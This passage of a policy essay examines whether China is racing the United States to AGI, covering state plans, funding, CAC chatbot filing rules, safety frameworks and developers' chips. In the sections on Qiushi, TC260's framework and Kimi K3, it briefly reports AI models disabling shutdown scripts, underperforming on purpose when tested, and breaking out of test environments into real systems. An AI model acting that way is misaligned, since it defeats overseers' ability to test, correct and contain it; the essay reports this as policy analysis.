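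Newer evidence about the companies counts against Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the race to AGI is between American companies. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that he was "an outlier" in thinking Chinese firms are more serious about AGI than most people believe. He said some now talk about self-improving AI on earnings calls. Thompson adds that a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026 showed Liang's devotion to building AGI, and finds that experts have become less certain that China isn't pursuing it. This evidence does much less to weaken Chan's account of policymakers, or Sheehan's and the Skeptic's accounts of the state.

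Even Chorzempa says that the Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers, which expect the Americans to do the hard work on alignment and security and plan to build on it. A fast follower needs to stay close to the leader but has no particular need to overtake it.

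## What the Chinese state says it wants from AI and pays for

People on both sides of the argument about China's aim cite the same three government documents. The 2017 development plan announced the goal of leading the world in AI. The AI Plus initiative of 2025 mostly promotes use of the technology. The national five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 includes both goals and adds domestic chip production. None of the three orders anyone to reach AGI before the United States.

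### From world leadership to everyday use

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on July 20, 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) calls it a "seminal document". Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to Bloomberg's *China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017), the State Council also wanted AI to be a "new, important" driver of growth by 2020, and the industry to produce more than 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) a year by 2025.

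This is still the best documentary evidence that China wants to be first in AI generally, but it is much weaker evidence that China aims to be first to AGI. The State Council wrote it five years before ChatGPT, and a country could meet an output target by selling face-recognition cameras and translation software.

The AI Plus guidelines, which the State Council issued in August 2025, set targets for adoption. More than 70% of the relevant users should have smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030, though the guidelines are vague about how to measure this. By 2035 China should have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society". Transformer compares the initiative to Internet Plus, a 2015 programme to spread internet use across every industry, and argues that its most urgent purposes are to lift the economy and cope with an ageing population.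 The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's top economic planning body, compared AI in the *People's Daily* to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. China could probably meet every AI Plus target with models no better than those it had in 2025. Better models would make adoption easier, so the state has a reason to want them, but it doesn't need them before anyone else.

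The national legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers the whole economy, on March 12, 2026. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* finds that on AI, Beijing prioritizes broad deployment over an exclusive focus on the frontier. The plan still includes frontier research. In the *People's Daily* article *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径*, Chen Zhimin (2026) lists breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology first among the AI tasks for the period, followed by chips, industrial datasets, open-source development and low-carbon computing.

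Sources interpret the plan's phrase "extraordinary measures" differently. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) connects it with AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields, whereas Chan, in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), sees a particular focus on semiconductors. Chan's reading fits the Party Central Committee's October 2025 proposals for the plan, which promised extraordinary measures for chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, but did not list AI models.

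### A phrase with two translations

The statement in the five-year plan that matters most for the race premise is that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" (探索通用人工智能发展路径). It comes after the government encourages work on agents, robots and a few other kinds of AI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, but whether it does depends on how one translates 通用人工智能.

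The last four characters mean artificial intelligence. The first two, 通用, mean "for general use", as in a spare part that fits many machines. The phrase is the standard Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can equally mean general-purpose AI, a system that handles many tasks instead of one. English speakers rarely confuse the two. They agree that ChatGPT is general-purpose but still argue over whether anything like it is AGI. The *People's Daily* seems to have meant general-purpose AI when it explained the Politburo's use of the phrase in 2023.

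An American who reads "AGI" in a Chinese plan may therefore think that Beijing has joined the race, while a Chinese official may think only that it wants more versatile software. A user of the web forum LessWrong posted the sentence under the title *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, but complained that half a sentence in a 140-page document was very little for the most important invention in history, and suspected that the plan's drafters didn't grasp what it meant. Another user replied that the phrase had appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose" was the better translation. Someone else objected that those earlier plans were not five-year plans, which set the country's main priorities and usually affect how officials earn promotion.

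If the phrase meant general-purpose AI in 2017, it may still mean that in 2026, but usage may also have shifted towards AGI. In November 2026 the *Guangming Daily*, a national Party newspaper, published an essay by Fan Yaolin, who works at a research centre of the industry ministry. *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* (Fan, 2026) puts "AGI" in Latin letters directly after the Chinese phrase and discusses whether society needs it. Fan answers that it does, but only a kind that people can observe, constrain and hold to account, and he doubts that developers can build AGI first and add guardrails later. He also rejects the argument between those who want more capability and those who want to pause, because he thinks both treat generality as a question of how far and how fast to go.

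So at least some people close to the Chinese government now use the phrase for AGI, though they may still imagine something tamer than Americans do. In a *China Daily* interview carried in Macau Post Daily's *Superintelligence development*, the interviewee defines AGI as an "information processing tool" that approaches or reaches human intelligence, and describes superintelligence as "life-like" and hard to control. The *People's Daily* commentator Peng Fei drew a similar line in Peng and Zeng (2026), *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, contrasting people's enthusiasm for general AI with the way they talk about superintelligence. A government that makes this distinction could want AGI without wanting the superintelligence that is supposed to make the race decisive.

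The translation matters less than the dispute suggests. If the phrase means AGI, the government has promised only to explore ways of developing it, without a date, a budget or any mention of being first. If it means general-purpose AI, that still doesn't rule out AGI, since a laboratory that makes its models more and more versatile may get there anyway. The cautious verb "explore" is better evidence of how committed the state is than the noun that follows it. Officials would also find it much harder to show that they had explored a path than to count how many factories use AI.

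### What the money buys

Chinese governments spend heavily on technology, but mostly not on giant AI models. The largest sum comes from a national venture capital guidance fund of about a trillion yuan ($138 billion), which is separate from the Bank of China's similar promise. The state puts in some of the money to attract the rest from local governments and private investors. Chan describes robots and other embodied AI as one of the fund's key targets. The fund is meant to run for 20 years, while four American companies plan to spend more than four times its total in 2026 alone.

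Funds with a narrower purpose give a better idea of the state's priorities. In 2024 the state set up its third national semiconductor fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In January 2025 it set up a national fund for the AI industry, with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). Some of the semiconductor money may end up supporting AI, since better chips would help Chinese developers build more powerful models, but chips are also needed for phones, cars and missiles.

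Local governments add subsidies, including vouchers that let small companies rent computing power cheaply. Nobody seems to have a reliable total, because hundreds of cities and provinces run separate schemes. Each local government wants its own AI companies and data centre, so the money tends to scatter chips around the country. If the central government tried to gather everything in one place, it would first have to overcome opposition from the provinces. In July 2025 Xi asked officials whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

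China's armed forces also buy AI. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the five-year plan gives priority to the army's move towards "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI, unmanned vehicles and autonomous systems. China publishes no total for its military spending on AI, but it says it wants AI for particular jobs, such as flying drones or speeding up decisions in combat. These uses give American generals good reason to worry about China, and they could make a lead in AI militarily valuable even without superintelligence. They are little evidence that China is pursuing AGI, since an army can put AI into thousands of drones without anyone trying to build a machine that does the work of a scientist.

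"Eastern Data, Western Computing", which the government launched in 2022, is the closest thing China has to a national programme for computing power. It encourages companies to build data centres in the western provinces, where electricity is cheap, and connects them to eastern cities. The programme determines where many of China's chips go and lets distant users share them, but it doesn't give them to one developer for one enormous training run. *AI 2027* describes that kind of pooling, and Transformer says it has not happened.

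### Looking for a Manhattan Project

Claims of a central Chinese AGI programme date back to at least 2017. That year, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". If the project did exist in 2017, any results from the nine years since would have to be better hidden than anything else in Chinese AI.

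Chan does compare China's drive to make advanced chips without foreign help to the Manhattan Project, and that drive is a better guide to what a real one would look like. In 2014 the state set a goal of leading every major part of the semiconductor industry by 2030. Chan says that Huawei now coordinates a network of chip factories and equipment makers, several of which receive government support. They hope to increase output of advanced chips fivefold within a year or two. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the tool that prints the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. The prototype is probably years from being useful.

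Beijing had strong reasons to keep that machine secret, but Reuters found out about it. The comparison is imperfect, because a chip programme needs thousands of suppliers and an AI laboratory needs fewer. But it suggests that when the Chinese state badly wants a technology, outsiders can see an organisation in charge, funding with a clear purpose, urgent language in the plans and unusual demands on companies.

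For AGI, most of these signs are missing. No company or ministry has Huawei's role. The state has not ordered Alibaba or Tencent to hand over chips to a rival, which would be hard to keep secret, and in January it responded to the offer of Nvidia's H200 by protecting Chinese chipmakers. Leading developers still publish technical reports and release their models' weights. Outsiders would learn a lot if that changed, because a government that expected AGI to bring lasting dominance would probably not let its best laboratories share each advance with the Americans.

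Some signs are present, though. China's leaders give AI a great deal of attention, and Xi himself opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The Party also has a doctrine, the "new whole-nation system", for mobilising the country behind a technology. Yang Jianlei (2026) applied it to AI in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, published in *Red Flag Manuscript*, a journal that belongs to the Party's main theoretical magazine. Yang argues that the system can concentrate resources, prevent wasteful duplication and support long, risky research. He regrets that China has been good at following while the core ideas behind deep learning and large models came mostly from the West, and he calls moving from following to leading the key problem to solve.

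Yang does want to race in a sense, but the AI he has in mind is a "production tool" without a will of its own, and he warns that treating it as a new kind of mind could lead to strategic misjudgement. He wants China to abandon what he calls the Western "brute-force aesthetic" of piling up chips and electricity, and to improve its models by using them in millions of factories. An American laboratory preparing for superintelligence would consider that approach slow. Yang may favour it partly because China has little choice, since he admits that the country lacks the best training chips.

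The absence of pooled chips is probably the strongest of these signs, because today's best-known methods need enormous amounts of computing power. It would be much weaker if someone found a way to reach AGI with far less of it. The chip programme could also be the first stage of an AGI project, in which the state secures its supply before committing itself. Nothing published so far shows whether this is the case or the state wants chips only for the usual commercial and military reasons.

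### The warning in Qiushi

Until recently, official Chinese warnings about AI mostly concerned people misusing it. On September 13, 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI's dangers. He warned that AI could pose an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (2026). China had just dismissed American talk of extinction as "fearmongering", and Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear was people using AI to tear society apart. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, Puel (2026) likewise thinks China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control.

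Then, on November 16, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Party's leading theoretical journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, signed Qing Yuan (2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, which could even threaten human survival. That is close to the central argument of Western writers on AI risk.

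*Trump on superintelligence* (Thibodeau, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Thibodeau adds two reasons for caution. The article may express only the journal's own view, and some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 to mean only a looser "burst" of intelligence. The second doubt seems weaker in context, because in the preceding paragraph Qing Yuan describes AI as able to improve itself repeatedly and says that advanced agents already show signs of continuous "self-evolution".

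*Qiushi*'s website had also discussed the risk before the warning appeared. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face. Zhong Yan wrote about the incident on the website in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026). The article explained Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the planet into paperclips and reported a growing view that losing control of AI is a real risk. Zhong concluded that countries must certainly not refuse to develop AI but should govern it faster, and blamed the United States for paying too little attention to safety. On November 27, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), published online under the magazine's own name, repeated Qing Yuan's warning about human survival word for word, so the editors evidently didn't consider it a mistake.

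Qing Yuan's proposed remedies make the case for a change of policy look weak. The article asks for shared safety technology, early warning systems, red lines and enough freedom for industry to experiment, but it does not propose a pause, a limit on computing power or any other way to slow down. It suggests that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health. Someone who expected an intelligence explosion within a few years would surely want to start with something else. Qing Yuan also blames unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs, so the warning about AI is also an argument for dropping policies that China dislikes.

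The article presents the risk as one that no country can handle alone. A reader who thinks China is racing could still take it as the awakening that Aschenbrenner predicted, because if Party theorists now believe in an intelligence explosion, they may soon conclude that China had better control the first one. Governments have drawn both conclusions from the same fear before. The article does weaken the claim that nobody near the top in China thinks about AI in this way. To count as policy, the warning would have to appear in a speech by Xi, a Politburo statement or a State Council document, or in binding rules that make developers test for it.

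At the Shanghai conference, Xi asked how humans should live with machines that begin to think, and said that AI must always remain under human control. 新华社's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), a commentary from China's state news agency, lists the speech's four points: open development, attention to risk, respect for different civilisations and better global governance. Xi spoke of risks that arise inside AI systems as well as from their use. He also said that AI should be a symphony of international cooperation and not one country's solo. The speech is compatible with the *Qiushi* article but does not go nearly as far. Neither the Xinhua commentary nor Chen Zhimin's article in the *People's Daily* mentions any threat to human survival.

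### Reading documents from a closed system

The Chinese government does not publish its leaders' debates, and it punishes people who leak them, but some of its public statements are better evidence of what the leaders want than others. The five-year plan and the AI Plus guidelines are mostly instructions to provincial officials, state banks and companies, who can't carry out a policy they haven't heard about. If the leaders secretly wanted the whole country to work on AGI, telling it to put AI into hospitals and factories would divert a lot of money and work from that goal. Xi's remark about a symphony, made in a speech to foreign guests in Shanghai, is weaker evidence of what he wants because a speech doesn't commit any resources.

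Chinese officials may also have dropped their bolder language on AI to avoid alarming other countries. In 2018, after Made in China 2025, the country's plan for leading in advanced manufacturing, had alarmed Washington, they largely stopped mentioning it in public but kept pursuing its goals. The same motive would explain why in 2017 the government set a date for leading the world in AI but now sounds more modest. This explanation fits badly with the five-year plan, however, in which the government chose to mention general AI.

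Outsiders can also learn about Chinese policy from the country's scientists and policy advisers. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on the Logogram blog, argues that Xi does not set all policy and that what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas" helps shape it. Scientists' and advisers' essays sometimes contain ideas that later appear in official plans. Fan's essay and the *Qiushi* article might be early signs of such plans, though many essays never become policy.

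That source may be getting less reliable. Intelligence Online's *Le PCC musèle ses troupes pour aveugler les Américains* (2026) reports that before Xi's visit to the United States, Beijing tightened control over what officials, academics and financiers could say, to avoid giving Washington clues. If those controls lasted into November, Chinese experts' silence about AGI means less than it did. The controls would also make the *Qiushi* article harder to dismiss as one writer's opinion, because it was published three days before Xi met Trump again, when editors had most reason to be careful. Someone senior may have approved the article's warning, either because the Party had begun to believe it or because it wanted the Americans to read it.

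## Whether China's AI rules slow its developers

Since August 2023, companies in China have needed the government's acceptance before offering a chatbot to the public. The United States had nothing comparable at the time. People who doubt that China is racing cite this as a sign that the state will hold its companies back. People who believe in the race reply that officials mostly check what the chatbot says about politics, and that the company can train whatever it likes in the meantime. Both descriptions are largely accurate, so whether the rules slow developers depends largely on which stage of AI development they affect.

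### From a trained model to a public chatbot

The main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI, which China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued with six other agencies in July 2023. Providers of any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC before launch (Covington, 2023). In practice, this covers nearly every public chatbot and image generator.

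*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 ChinaTalk article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, describes how companies comply with China's AI rules, drawing on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers. A company first registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality. For a public product, it must then complete a second, much harder filing. It submits its own security assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates accounts so that officials can test the model before release. If they dislike the answers, the company fine-tunes the model, training it a little further to change its behaviour, and the officials test it again. No company formally fails, but some may repeat this process for a long time.

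Baidu's Ernie Bot went through the process early. Baidu opened it to invited users in March 2023 and to everyone on August 31, sixteen days after the rules took effect. The government was still writing the rules for most of those five and a half months of limited release. Bit Wise found two filings for the model, one for the consumer app and website and another for products sold to businesses. For a company starting now, Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System*, a vendor's guide, estimates that a full filing takes three to six months. An app that connects to a model already on file needs only a lighter provincial registration.

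Updates to a service that regulators have already accepted seem to clear review faster. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, less than four weeks after V3, and added each model to its public chatbot immediately. Either officials had tested R1 in advance, or a new model in an accepted service doesn't need its own full round of testing.

Once the service is running, the company must display the model's name and filing number. Since September 2025 it has also had to label what the model generates, with a visible notice and metadata hidden in the file. The CAC has begun to punish companies that don't. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned Jianying and Jimeng AI, two ByteDance products, for labelling violations.

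Scholars disagree about whether all this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, has written that many companies now merely register their assessments. Matt Sheehan has written that officials withhold acceptance until they are satisfied, which makes the process more like licensing. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan. Still, a great many companies gain acceptance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts 64 accepted services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, puts the total at 796 by the end of February 2026, an increase of nearly 500 in fourteen months. These figures don't show how long anyone waited, because the CAC publishes only the successes.

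### What a company can do without asking

The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures covered generative AI regardless of its audience. The final version covers only services offered to the public in China. A company's internal research and employee-only tools generally fall outside the filing system, according to AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*. A laboratory can therefore train a far more capable model than any it has released, and use it to build the next one, without showing it to the CAC.

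This exemption matters a great deal for the race premise because the intelligence explosion that *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner describe would happen inside the laboratories. China's filing rules would barely affect a developer at that stage. They would delay its next chatbot, along with some revenue and user feedback, but its researchers could keep working.

The rules probably do add work earlier in development, because developers have to screen their training data and teach models what not to say. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* describes Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu as rushing to match American rivals while complying with more regulations than those rivals face. But a company can launch abroad while it waits for approval at home, as Bit Wise points out, so even the delay to its products may be partial.

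The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, mentions AI for the first time, in an article that promises state support for research, training data and computing power, along with better ethical rules and safety supervision. The article offers a company planning a large training run more encouragement than restraint. The amendments also raise fines for breaches of network security.

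### Politics first, catastrophe later

The content tests are based on a technical standard, the *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, counts more than 30 risks named in it. Some, such as bias and leaks of personal data, are concerns in other countries too. Others reflect Chinese censorship, including how a model answers questions about the country's political system and history. Under the 2024 version, a model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones, many of which were about China. A developer therefore could not pass by making its chatbot refuse all questions about the country.

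Under the same standard, companies should pay close attention to long-term risks, such as AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and to the danger of someone using a model to make biological or chemical weapons, but the standard sets no pass mark for any of these. A model could in principle meet the censorship requirements and still be able to help a terrorist make such a weapon.

Chinese officials address catastrophic risk mainly in a separate, voluntary document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published three versions under the CAC's guidance, each more urgent in its language than the last. In 2024 the committee wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that acquired resources, replicated itself and sought power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).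 In 2025 it added that such an AI might emerge after a sudden leap in intelligence. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September, says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement, and that people should be alert to whether it will outrun their ability to foresee and control it.

The third version also describes how some models reportedly disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, some performed worse on purpose when they noticed a test, and some broke out of a test environment into real systems. The same behaviours worry Western researchers. The committee wants shared international guidelines on catastrophic risk. But in a single sentence it also asks for equal weight on development and safety and calls promoting AI innovation "the first priority". It blames "individual countries" for using export controls to cut off supplies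 of chips and software, which it also lists as a safety risk.

No binding rule yet requires developers to test for the threat to human survival that the *Qiushi* article described. The closest measure is a set of guidelines that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026 on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Straits Times reports that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions, and that the named risks include "operational loss of control". That wording would cover an agent that deletes a company's files, so the guidelines may concern ordinary reliability more than human survival.

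Other recent rules concern more immediate harms. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for companion chatbots, which would require providers to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and to have a person take over when a user talks about suicide. In July 2026 the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) as the concerns. In November, twenty organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent signed a voluntary pact on agents. One of the pact's eight measures, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026), is to deploy agents faster in industry.

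A comprehensive AI law could change this. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that China still has no such law, although officials said in November that they would speed up work on one. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of news reports, describes planned standards that would begin at the development stage, where the present rules are weakest. The reports give no date. The state planning agency had also promised in July to speed up the legislation. According to 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, the agency's spokesman added that China's computing capacity for AI had grown to 2.8 times its level of a year earlier, and nothing he said about the law suggested that it would limit that growth.

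### What Chinese developers publish about dangerous capabilities

Chinese companies have made some voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk. Around the time of R1's release, sixteen announced safety commitments that Carnegie considers substantially similar to those that companies from several countries had made in Seoul in May 2024. Weeks later, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the association's emergence a pivotal moment for governing the most advanced AI in China, but also identifies substantial domestic obstacles.

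Published test results are harder to find. The best-known come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also builds models. In July 2025 it reported on tests of leading Chinese and American models for risks including cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It found that none had crossed its red lines. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have generally published much less about such tests than Anthropic and OpenAI, which usually describe them when they release a model. The Chinese companies may run tests that they don't publish, but outsiders can't assess those.

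Chinese research on AI safety is growing. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites a count by Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, of 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. However, most of the research groups are at universities, and their papers do not require companies to delay anything.

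In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment run by the British government's AI Security Institute. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, argues that companies and researchers in China and the United States need direct channels for sharing safety information. China's present licensing system could have approved Kimi K3 without anyone looking for such behaviour, but a system built around dangerous capabilities might have caught it before release.

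### Strict when confident, lenient when behind

The strongest evidence that Beijing will slow its technology companies predates ChatGPT. Between 2020 and 2022, the authorities stopped the payments company Ant Group from listing on the stock market, fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion, and all but destroyed the private tutoring industry. They also issued the first rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. These actions show that the government can hurt its own companies for political reasons.

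Carnegie describes the crackdown as part of a cycle in which China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosen it when they feel weak. In 2021 the economy grew by 8.4%, and Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition. Many in the Party thought China had largely caught up with the United States in AI, so strict rules seemed to carry little risk.

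The release of ChatGPT in late 2022, during an economic slump, ended that confidence. The CAC's first response was still strict. Its April 2023 draft required training data and outputs to meet standards of truth and accuracy that no developer could have guaranteed. Scholars objected publicly, and Baidu and other companies lobbied in private. By July the government had softened the draft, asking providers instead to take effective measures to improve their data. The planning agency, whose main concern is growth, signed the final version directly after the CAC. The government also postponed its plans for a comprehensive AI law.

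This episode supports the view that China relaxes its rules when growth matters more. It is also one of the better-documented cases of China changing its AI policy because of an American advance, which supports the response claim in the race premise. How strongly it supports that claim is unclear, because youth unemployment reached 21.3% that June, and the government might have gone easier on companies even if OpenAI had never released anything. The government was also trying to catch up in a commercial technology, which doesn't require any interest in AGI.

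Since DeepSeek's success, the two causes have pushed policy in opposite directions, because China's leaders are confident about AI but worried about the economy. Carnegie could not say in 2025 which would prevail, and the record since then is mixed. Officials have enforced the labelling rules and written new ones for agents, but they have also accepted new services faster than before. China's highest court has been fairly lenient with software developers. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that under a new opinion from the court, the provider of a generative AI service is liable for harm only if it was at fault. Carnegie's theory rests on only a few cycles, so a mixed result neither confirms nor refutes it.

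Some of the recent tightening protects a valuable technology from rivals and has little to do with slowing developers. Carnegie cites reports that provincial officials screened investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's leaders and told recruiters not to approach its staff, and that some employees had surrendered their passports. In July 2026 the authorities talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) about limiting foreign access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). A government in a race would want such measures. An order to stop publishing model weights would serve the same purpose, even though it would look like stricter regulation.

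Beijing has given no such order yet. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government insists on both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

### Would China "do the same"?

American opponents of AI regulation have often argued that rules would bind American companies and leave Chinese ones free. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". After DeepSeek's R1 appeared, David Sacks defended Trump's decision to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, saying the order had hampered American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". Transformer reports both examples.

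By then Chinese companies had been submitting their chatbots to official tests for well over a year. China does regulate AI, though mostly not for the dangers that SB 1047 addressed. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told The New York Times that OpenAI and Alibaba have quite different legal duties to test their models before release. A newer California law makes developers plan for an AI that escapes human control or causes many deaths, whereas China's rules focus more on information and personal data.

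Even the better version of the argument does little to show that an American safety law would put China ahead. A law requiring American developers to test their models before release would impose roughly the kind of burden that Chinese developers already carry. A law limiting training itself would be different, because neither country limits training now and nothing in China's rules suggests that Beijing would follow if the United States did so first.

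Chinese officials already have access to public models before release and can keep them offline, and they could add tests for dangerous capabilities to their existing tests for political content. So far they have used this power mainly to protect the Party's control over information. If the Party came to see advanced AI as a threat to its own rule, as the minister of state security suggested in September, it might use the same power for safety, and it would face fewer lawsuits and lobbyists than Congress would.

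## What Chinese developers aim at and what chips and money they have

China's rules leave developers mostly free to train what they like, so their progress depends more on their goals and budgets than on regulation. Several of their founders say they want AGI. Chinese developers have far less money and computing power than their American rivals, and until November 2026 they made up part of the difference with American chips and the outputs of American models.

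### What the founders say

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has made the statements about AGI that are hardest to dismiss. In July 2024 he told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that his company was aiming for AGI, that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever, and that his problem was getting advanced chips, not money. His own hedge fund was paying for DeepSeek and he had no plans to seek outside investors, so he wasn't saying this to raise funds. He did need researchers, though, and talk of AGI helps to recruit them. In May 2026, however, he was speaking to investors when he made the remarks on AGI that later leaked.

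Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that the company's main goal was to pursue AGI. That September, at Alibaba's annual cloud conference, he said that AGI was only the beginning and the final aim was a superintelligence that could improve itself. Alibaba rents out computing power, so it benefits if customers and shareholders expect AI to need much more of it.

Zhipu (Z.ai) and Moonshot have also called AGI their goal. But Tang Jie, a Zhipu co-founder, warned in January 2026 that the gap with the United States might be widening, despite the popularity of Chinese open-weight models. Zhipu had just gone public, so he had good reason to sound more optimistic.

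Pony Ma, the head of Tencent, told shareholders in May 2023 that AI was an opportunity comparable to the industrial revolution, but that over such a long period it doesn't much matter who brings out the light bulb a month earlier. He came close to denying that being first brings any advantage. But Tencent had no public chatbot at the time, so he had a reason to play down the importance of speed.

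In his article for Brookings, Chan treats Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry that talks less than the American one about AGI as a turning point in history. It is hard to know how much their statements prove. The founders' need for investors isn't reason enough to dismiss them, since the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic need investors too, and few people doubt that they are trying to build AGI. But a founder can want AGI without needing to have it before the Americans do. How these companies use their scarce money and chips is better evidence than what they say, because whatever they use on one project is unavailable for others.

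### Money and computing power

Alibaba is one of the richest AI developers in China, and it plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. Chan points out that Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. That averages more than $160 billion per company, about nine times Alibaba's planned yearly spending.

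This comparison makes the gap look a little larger than it is, because Tencent, ByteDance and others are also spending, and some of the American money pays for ordinary cloud services. But China would need many more companies spending as much as Alibaba to close the gap. Moonshot, which built one of the strongest Chinese models, rents the computing power it uses for training.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, used satellite images to compare individual sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect the campus to remain far behind until at least 2028. It can supply up to 286 megawatts to its AI computers, and China has plenty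 of electricity to add, but Huawei's chips do less work per watt. Aschenbrenner had expected the largest data centres to run short of electricity before chips, but in China chips have run short first.

The difference in computing power between the countries is smaller than the difference between their biggest sites. According to a tracker described in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%. This seven-to-one ratio is a bit lower than Parrack's estimate of nine to one. American companies don't share their chips with each other, so no single American laboratory has seven times China's computing power. But if five companies divided the American total equally, each would have more than all of China.

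### Smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation

Chinese developers have used three American inputs that the US government would like to deny them. The first is smuggled chips. A researcher quoted by EconoTimes divides the AI computing power inside China into roughly equal thirds: chips made in China, legally imported chips, and smuggled chips. The smuggled third is the least certain, and the main evidence for it is indirect. After the United States barred direct exports, Malaysia's server sales to China rose by several billion dollars, and the servers were so expensive that they were almost certainly for AI. The trade seems to have peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025. After that, either the rules began to work or the smugglers got better at hiding their shipments.

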